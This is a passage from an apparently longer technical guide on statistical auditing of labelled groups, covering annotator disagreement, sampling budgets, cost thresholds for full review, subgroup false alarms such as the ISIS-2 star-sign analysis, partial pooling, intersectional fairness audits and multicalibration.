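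Judges can also give the same label for different reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain their decisions about whether one sentence followed from another. In about 13% of the cases, people who chose the same label had understood the text differently. This counts as agreement when a coefficient is calculated. The new annotators also disagreed about some of the study's 12 items on which the original annotators had all agreed.

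Unclear instructions can cause differences that look like real disagreement. In *CUA-SWE*, many differences between the two reviewers were about whether to record something as "not observed" or "unknown". Reviewers could agree about what happened and still choose different words for it. On one question about where a repair had gone wrong, the two reviewers agreed on only 15 of 32 records. When the researchers examined 110 differences in all, they changed 17 of the main reviewer's answers. One way to check for unclear instructions is to clarify them and give the same cases to new judges. If the disagreement mostly disappears, the wording was probably the cause.

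### More cases or more judges

An auditor who can afford 300 judgments could get one on each of 300 cases or five on each of 60. If $N$ is the number of cases, the variance of the estimated pooled rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NK}.$$

With a fixed total of $NK$, the second term doesn't change, and the first is smallest when $N$ is as large as possible. So one judge per case is best for estimating the pooled rate, at least if each judgment comes from a new random judge and finding more cases costs nothing. Using the variances from the example with 100 cases, 300 judgments would give these results:

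| Cases × judges | Standard error of the pooled rate | Chance of including a misfit case if 5% are misfits | Reliability of each case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 2.8 points | Over 99.9% | 0.44 |
| 100 × 3 | 3.9 points | 99.4% | 0.70 |
| 60 × 5 | 4.7 points | 95.4% | 0.80 |
| 10 × 30 | 10.5 points | 40.1% | 0.96 |

The first design can't separate case differences from judge disagreement, and the last sees too few cases to describe the group.

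Research on testing AI models has reached apparently opposite conclusions about this choice. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per case is best for finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, which makes the better classifier's expected lead in the test 1.42 times as large. But spreading the same number of labels over three times as many cases reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, which helps more.

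The theorem assumes that judges are right more than half the time on every case and that the right answer is the one most of the pool would choose. It can fail if unlabeled cases are expensive or if the judges' mistakes systematically favor the worse classifier.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) concluded instead that adding judges is often more effective than adding cases. The paper used five sets of real judgments to simulate comparisons between a model that matched the judges and a noisier copy. Its results agree with Dorner and Hardt's when the score depends on the majority verdict, since one or two judges per case were best on four of the five datasets. When the score compared the whole range of opinion, 40 to 240 judges per case were best, with budgets of 250 to 1,000 judgments. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) therefore recommends more cases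 for matching a majority and more judges for capturing the range of opinion.

That second recommendation doesn't apply to measuring how mixed a group is. For toxic comments, the best design spread 1,000 judgments over only about eight comments, with 120 judges for each. If 5% of a group were misfit cases, a sample of eight would include none of them two thirds of the time. The advantage of many judges also depends on the statistical test. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals for the same score, the best number of judges per case on the real datasets was between one and eight.

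Both papers treat the judgments on each case as independent of those on other cases, although the same people usually judge many cases. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each judgment. On toxic comments, where the same people judged batches of 20, accounting for this raised the number of judgments needed to compare two models' accuracy from 500 to 2,500. On chatbot conversations, it raised the best number of judges for comparing the range of opinion from 40 to 100. If an auditor uses the same five judges throughout and they happen to be strict, adding cases won't correct for their strictness.

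An auditor with a small budget may learn less by spreading it over as many people as possible. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that when there were few comparisons in total, adding judges could make a ranking worse, because each judge made too few comparisons to reveal their standards. Adding judges helped when there were many comparisons.

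A second or third opinion on the same case is useful, but much less so than the first. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra vote on a case helped predict the rest of the panel's votes. Across three datasets, the second extra vote helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the cases also worked better than concentrating it on some of them in all 15 settings tested, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

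For an unfamiliar group, having three judges assess each of 100 random cases is a reasonable start. That is enough to estimate both variances, and the sample will probably include at least one misfit case if misfits make up 3% or more of the group. Having the judges reassess 20 or 30 of those cases a few weeks later would give a first idea of how much of their disagreement is random error.

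## Deciding when a finer audit is worth its cost

Once a sample has given a rough idea of how many misfit cases a group contains, someone has to decide whether to keep the group label or check every case. Suppose a review costs $c$, each misfit case left under the wrong label causes a loss of $L$, and a share $s$ of the $N$ cases are misfits. Reviewing them all costs $cN$ and prevents a loss of $sNL$, so it pays when

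$$sL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If reviewing a case costs \$2 and a misfit costs \$50, a full review is worth its cost when more than 4% of the cases are misfits, whatever the size of the group. In a group of 1,000 cases with 1% misfits, the label causes \$500 of losses and a full review would cost \$2,000, so it's better to keep the label. With 10% misfits, the losses are \$5,000, so the review is worth its cost.

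The quality expert W. Edwards Deming published the same rule for factories in 1986. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, agrees with its logic but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The same is true of many wrong labels. It can help to start from the break-even cost instead. At a 1% misfit rate and \$2 a review, checking everything pays only if a misfit costs more than \$200, and people may find it easier to judge whether a mistake is that serious than to put a price on it.

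The rule assumes perfect reviewers. If they recognize only 60% of misfits, the threshold rises from 4% to 6.7%. If they also change 2% of the correct labels to wrong ones, each costing \$50, it rises to 9.7%.

### Using a pilot sample

Now suppose that half of all such groups have 1% misfits and half have 10%, and nobody knows which kind a particular group is. The average is 5.5%, which is above the threshold, so without more information it's best to review everything, at \$2,000 a group. Keeping every label would cost \$2,750 on average. Someone who could tell the two kinds apart would keep the labels in the 1% groups, losing \$500 each, and review the 10% groups for \$2,000 each, an average of \$1,250. A pilot can therefore save at most \$750 a group.

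Consider a pilot of 40 random cases, followed by a full review if two or more are misfits.

1. Find how often each kind of group goes to full review. Two or more misfits turn up 6.1% of the time in a 1% group and 92.0% of the time in a 10% group.
2. Add up the cost of each outcome. The pilot costs \$80, and a full review brings the total to \$2,000. If the review stops after the pilot, the other 960 cases contain about 9.6 misfits in a 1% group, for a total cost of \$560, or 96 in a 10% group, for a total of \$4,880.
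3. Average the outcomes. A 1% group costs $0.061 \times 2{,}000 + 0.939 \times 560$, or about \$650. A 10% group costs $0.920 \times 2{,}000 + 0.080 \times 4{,}880$, or about \$2,230. The overall average is about \$1,440.

The cutoff of two misfits follows from the odds that the group's misfit rate is 10% rather than 1%, which start at 1 to 1. A misfit is ten times as likely in a 10% group as in a 1% group, so each one multiplies the odds by 10. Each case that fits multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or 10/11. Full review is worthwhile if the chance of a 10% group is more than one third, because the expected misfit rate is then above 4%. After one misfit and 39 fitting cases, that chance is 20% and the expected rate is 2.8%, so the label should stay. After two misfits and 38 fitting cases, the chance is 73% and the expected rate is 7.6%, so full review is worthwhile.

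Larger pilots make fewer wrong decisions, but they also spend more on groups that didn't need the attention. The table uses a suitable cutoff for each size:

| Pilot | Misfits that trigger a full review | Average cost per group |
|---|---|---|
| None, review everything | – | \$2,000 |
| 10 cases | 1 | \$1,850 |
| 20 cases | 1 | \$1,580 |
| 40 cases | 2 | \$1,440 |
| 100 cases | 4 | \$1,350 |
| 250 cases | 10 | \$1,440 |

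### When a pilot is worth nothing

A pilot has value only if one of its possible results would change the decision. In this example, the decision without a pilot is to review everything. Even seven fitting cases in a row leave the chance of a group with 10% misfits above one third, so a pilot of seven cases or fewer can't help. A pilot of any size is useless if all the plausible misfit rates are on the same side of the threshold. For example, if every group has either 5% or 10% misfits, reviewing everything is the right decision at both rates, so even a pilot that identified the rate perfectly wouldn't change it.

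Sampling also can't sort groups that are all alike. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, note that if a factory produces defects at a constant rate, the batches that fail inspection have the same underlying quality as those that pass. In their example, 4% of items are defective, inspecting a whole batch costs \$1.20 an item, and a defect costs \$10 if an inspector finds it and \$30 if it turns up later. They conclude that the US military's standard sampling plan saves money because it costs \$1.36 an item, compared with \$1.60 for inspecting everything.

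The comparison omits the cost of inspecting nothing, which is only $0.04 \times 30$, or \$1.20 an item. Inspecting an item also costs \$1.20, and finding a defect early saves \$20, so inspection is worth its cost only when the defect rate is above 1.20/20, or 6%. The rate for these items is 4%. One stricter plan seems to do slightly better, at \$1.18 an item, but that figure allows only \$600 for the full inspection of ten batches of 100, which would cost \$1,200.

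Sampling does little against very rare defects either. Baudin describes a supplier that delivers 1,000 parts a day and has had three defects in a million. A day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects, and inspecting 510 of the parts without finding a defect raises that only to 99.8%.

### Dividing a budget among groups

An auditor with many groups has to decide how many cases to review in each. If the aim is to estimate the overall misfit rate, the best division depends on the size of each group and how much its cases vary. Let $W_h$ be group $h$'s share of all cases, $s_h$ its misfit rate, and $S_h = \sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)}$ the standard deviation of its cases. With $n_h$ reviews in each group, the variance of the overall estimate is

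$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

One more review in group $h$ reduces this by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. As long as that figure is higher in one group than in another, moving a review to the first group helps. At the best division it is therefore the same everywhere, which means

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}.$$

This is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If reviews cost more in some groups, the auditor also divides each group's $W_hS_h$ by the square root of its review cost.

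The table divides 500 reviews among three groups in three ways:

| Group | Cases | Misfit rate | Loss per misfit | By size alone | Neyman | To prevent the most loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 2% | \$50 | 385 | 280 | 0 |
| B | 1,600 | 50% | \$50 | 77 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 800 | 1% | \$5,000 | 38 | 20 | 500 |

Neyman allocation lowers the standard error of the overall misfit rate from 1.04 percentage points to 0.86. Matching that precision by allocating reviews by group size alone would take about 730 reviews. Neyman allocation requires a rough estimate of each group's misfit rate, which the auditor can get from a small pilot in every group.

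But Neyman allocation is a poor way to catch rare, costly misfits. It gives group C only 20 reviews, because nearly all of C's cases fit the label, and a sample of 20 would contain no misfits 82% of the time. A review prevents an average loss of \$50 in group C, \$25 in group B and \$1 in group A. Spending all 500 reviews on group C would prevent about \$25,000 of losses, compared with \$6,280 under Neyman allocation. If the budget grew, the auditor should finish reviewing group C, then review group B, but never review all of group A, because each review costs \$2 and prevents only \$1 of losses on average.

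### The price of splitting

An auditor who finds a mixed group may want to split it and compare the parts. Each part has fewer cases, so its rate is less certain. With 20 equal parts, the standard error of each part's rate is about 4.5 times that of the whole sample's rate.

Splitting also creates more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose 20 subgroups don't really differ from the rest, and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

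$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each subgroup at the 0.25% level brings the overall chance of a false alarm down to about 5%. But an auditor then needs about 1.9 times as many cases in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

The best-known warning about this comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, a journal's editors or reviewers had asked for results by subgroup. The researchers eventually agreed to provide them, but published an analysis by star sign first. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the number of deaths within a month:

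| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but it seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. It seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns. The researchers had looked at all 12 signs and combined the two with the worst results.

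A test for a difference between subgroups might not have exposed the trick. If the two arms were about equal in size, the death counts for Libra and Gemini differ from those for the other signs with a p-value of about 0.02, which looks significant. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and the researchers chose their pair after seeing the results.

Subgroup findings of this kind have affected patients. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 people, only 179 of them women. The trial seemed to show that aspirin didn't prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. American regulators then approved aspirin for this use in men only, and didn't include women until 1998.

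A false alarm in a subgroup can also lead researchers to run an unnecessary second trial. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five stroke treatments that showed no significant benefit overall but seemed to help some patients. Researchers ran a new trial for each of those subgroups. Four, with about 3,800 patients in all, found no significant benefit, and the fifth stopped early and was never published. For example, patients who received the blood-pressure drug glyceryl trinitrate within six hours had about half the odds of a poor outcome in the first trial. In the follow-up, the odds were 25% higher with the drug, though this could easily be chance. The first trial had tested 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false alarm.

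Bath and colleagues picked these five examples to make a point, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often subgroup findings fail. One of the five findings may be real. When two trials of brain surgery are combined, patients with bleeding near the surface of the brain seem to benefit, though the evidence is borderline (p = 0.05), and the second trial may have been too small to detect the benefit. Bath and colleagues advise pursuing a subgroup only if, among other things, researchers defined it in advance, tested few others, and can explain why the treatment would help those patients and not the rest.

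Peto recommends giving little weight to the result in each subgroup and relying mainly on the proportional benefit in the whole trial. Treatment can still depend on a patient's risk. If a drug prevents a fifth of deaths, it lowers a 10% risk of death by two percentage points but a 1% risk by only 0.2 points, so a doctor might reasonably give it only to patients at high risk.

### Partial pooling

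Between trusting each subgroup's own result and ignoring it, there is a compromise called partial pooling. If $\bar y_j$ is the rate in the sample from subgroup $j$ and $\bar y$ is the overall rate, the estimate for the subgroup is

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,\bar y_j + (1-w_j)\,\bar y, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_j}.$$

$\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across subgroups, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of cases within a subgroup, and $n_j$ is the number of cases reviewed in subgroup $j$. A subgroup's own result counts for more when its sample is large or when the true rates differ more across subgroups. For star signs, $\tau^2$ is presumably zero, so $w_j$ is zero and every sign gets the overall result.

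Suppose clusters have 2% misfits on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. An auditor finds one misfit among 20 cases in one cluster and 20 among 400 in another, so both samples have a rate of 5%. The variance within a cluster is about $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$, which gives the sample rates weights of 0.19 and 0.82, with the remaining weight on the 2% average. The estimates are therefore 2.6% for the first cluster and 4.5% for the second. If the threshold for a full review is 4%, only the second cluster needs one.

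Partial pooling reduces the average error across many subgroups, but it can hide the one that matters most. It pulls a small subgroup's rate toward the average whether that rate is truly unusual or only looks unusual by chance. This is a serious drawback when the auditor is looking for hidden stratification, because the aim is to find the exceptional subgroup. A high raw rate in a small subgroup is a good reason to review more of its cases, even if the pooled estimate looks harmless.

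Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow information from other patients in a different way. They studied a model that helped a health system decide which Covid-19 patients to send to a dedicated hospital. Their earlier analysis had put Asian, American Indian and other patients into a single "all other races" group, because each group was too small to assess. The new method multiplies the overall error rate by a ratio. For example, if 10% of patients who would stay well get a false alarm, and a group makes up 2% of the patients who would stay well but 3% of the false alarms, its false-alarm rate is $10\% \times 3/2 = 15\%$.

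The method gains information by assuming that a patient's race doesn't help predict the outcome once the medical record is known, which lets it use data from similar patients in other groups. The formula alone adds no information, since it only rewrites the group's rate. In simulations with 200 patients, the new method always produced an estimate, while the older one sometimes had too little data to do so. Wastvedt and colleagues report that the method still worked when the assumption was somewhat wrong. But the assumption is a strong one in medicine, where records may leave out much of what makes one group sicker than another.

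### Finer categories don't always help

Training a model on the finest categories available seems a natural way to treat small groups well. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) tested this with 2018 census data from California. The researchers trained six algorithms, five of them designed to reduce unfairness, to predict people's income and travel time to work. The training data grouped Asian and Pacific Islander people into one category, two, or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Whichever grouping was used in training, the researchers compared results across the finest groups. They measured the largest gap between groups in how highly a model scored people who really had the outcome.

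Training on the finest categories did not always give the smallest gap. For travel time, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from an algorithm trained on only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being combined. They recommend choosing the training categories by experiment but always testing on the finest ones.

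In other tests, they trained models on one group at a time and measured how well each model predicted outcomes for Black women. The choice of training group made little difference for income, but for travel time the AUC was 0.67 after training on Black women and 0.59 after training on White men. Whether a separate category is worthwhile can therefore depend on the outcome being predicted, even for the same people.

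A larger study of hospital records found even less benefit from splitting. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, compared one model trained on all patients with separate models for each age group, sex or race, and with several methods that prioritize the group with the worst predictions. Their five tasks included predicting deaths among 212,140 hospital patients. With few exceptions, no alternative did better for any group than the single model. One exception was that separate models gave patients under 45 more accurate probabilities of death.

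Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping a particular group probably requires more data about it or more informative measurements. Their datasets were large and they split patients by only one characteristic at a time, so this conclusion may not hold for small datasets or for groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women.

A newer approach avoids splitting the data. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate AUC for each patient, using everyone in the dataset but giving more weight to similar people. The weights fall very quickly as similarity drops. Someone 80% similar to the patient counts for only $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%, as much as someone identical. Each AUC therefore still depends mostly on a small group of very similar people, which weakens the paper's claim that the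 method avoids losing statistical power.

Ren and colleagues used the method to divide people into those for whom a heart-disease model works well and those for whom it works badly. They report AUCs of 0.88 and 0.78 for these groups in a US health survey, but the 0.78 falls outside its reported confidence interval of 0.69 to 0.77, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. In a British dataset of 355,122 people, the two groups' AUCs differed by only 0.05.

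### Searching every overlapping subgroup

Testing one characteristic at a time can miss even an extreme problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and sex, and a model that approves only Black men and White women:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
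| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the White people. An auditor who checked only those four groups would find nothing wrong.

Checking every combination of characteristics quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. By requiring some of $d$ yes-or-no characteristics, an auditor can define $2^d$ groups, which is about 262,000 groups with 18 characteristics and a trillion with 40. Finding the worst group without checking them all is harder than getting enough data, because the sample needed to estimate all the rates at once grows only in proportion to $d$.

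Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a subgroup with an unusual approval rate is essentially the same problem as predicting the model's decisions from people's characteristics. Suppose a model approves half of all applicants but 70% of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of them. It must then approve 45% of the others. Someone who guesses "approved" for the subgroup and "rejected" for everyone else will be right $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.55 = 58\%$ of the time. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out people whose approval rate is unusual.

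Weak agnostic learning means finding such a rule whenever one exists, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under assumptions standard in complexity theory when Kearns and colleagues wrote, no method can always do this in polynomial time, even for simple groups such as "Black, female and under 30".

Ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules on real data, so they can often find badly treated groups too. Kearns and colleagues built a training method around this idea. An "auditor" algorithm repeatedly looks for the group with the worst violation, and a "learner" algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. They used it to train models on crime data with 18 protected characteristics. However, such a search can miss violations, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

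How the auditor defines a violation also matters. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group with 20% of the population can differ by up to five percentage points, while a group with 2% can differ by up to 50. Some allowance for size is necessary because small groups' rates are uncertain. Wang and colleagues object that weighting by size gives the least weight to underrepresented groups, which are often the groups an audit is meant to protect.

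No auditor can demand equal treatment for every possible group, because if a model makes any mistakes, someone can later define a group made up only of the people it got wrong.

### Multicalibration

Calibration is a related guarantee for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% chance turn out positive. This is a weak requirement, because a model can meet it without distinguishing between cases. In the mixed group at the start, where the judges unanimously approved three proposals and unanimously rejected two, a model that predicted a 60% chance of approval for every proposal would be perfectly calibrated.

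Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and there can be a great many of them. For each group $S$ in the collection and each predicted value $v$,

$$\big|\,v - \text{average true probability among members of } S \text{ predicted } v\,\big| \le \alpha,$$

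apart from a small fraction of cases. If one of the groups consists of the three approved proposals, predicting 60% for all five no longer passes.

To produce such a model, an algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value for which the average is wrong, shifts those predictions toward the correct average, and repeats. Each shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities overall, so the process eventually ends. The algorithm can start from any existing model without increasing its squared error. But finding the next group to correct is as hard in the worst case as the search that Kearns and colleagues studied.

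Multicalibration doesn't protect very small groups or groups outside the collection, and it doesn't correct biased data. It also doesn't equalize error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a daily forecast of an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, where it then rains on exactly 80% and 20% of days. On sunny days, the forecast was still 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

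Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable calibration error in the worst group, averaged over the predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of cases multicalibration needs grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while ordinary calibration needs only $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm required data in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^7$. An algorithm from 2025 achieved $1/\varepsilon^3$, and the 2026 proof shows that no method can do substantially better.

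The higher sample requirement applies when the number of groups grows as the auditor demands more accuracy. With a fixed number of groups, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough, because $k$ overlapping groups divide people into at most $2^k$ types and a model can estimate a rate for each. This is practical for three groups, which create at most eight types, but not for 20, which can create about a million.

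The best known methods also choose some predictions at random, so two people with identical records can get different predictions. That could be hard to defend to a patient or a loan applicant, even if the predictions are accurate on average.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis to predictions made up of several numbers. For $k$ numbers, an amount of data proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$ is enough, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Adding more groups therefore requires little extra data, but making the prediction about each case more detailed can require a great deal more.

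### When to stop

An auditor can stop sampling a group once no remaining result could change the decision. In the pilot of 40, two misfits are enough to trigger the full review, so an auditor who finds the second at the fifteenth case can start the review without checking the other 25. The auditor should write down the stopping rule before starting, because stopping whenever the results look convincing produces extra false alarms. For example, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the overall chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%.

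Splitting should stop when all the resulting parts would get the same treatment, or when the samples from them are too small to learn much from. The partial-pooling formula gives a rough guide to sample size. If fewer than $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ cases have been reviewed in a subgroup, its estimate depends more on the overall average than on its own cases. In the example with 2% misfits, that threshold is about 87 cases.

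If a search through many subgroups turns up a suspicious one, the auditor should test it again on cases that weren't used in the search. A single new test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how many subgroups the search covered. If the new sample doesn't confirm the finding, the auditor should usually stop, unless the sample was too small to detect a difference worth acting on.

Organizations that label new groups every week also need rules for when to resume finer audits. The military standard that Brown and Rutemiller studied allows smaller samples after ten batches in a row have passed with few defects. Inspection becomes stricter if two of the latest five batches fail, and returns to normal after five passes in a row. If strict inspection continues for ten batches, sampling stops until someone deals with the cause. A team labeling clusters could use similar rules, and return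 to full-sized samples whenever it changes the clustering software or the judges, since the old misfit rates may no longer apply.
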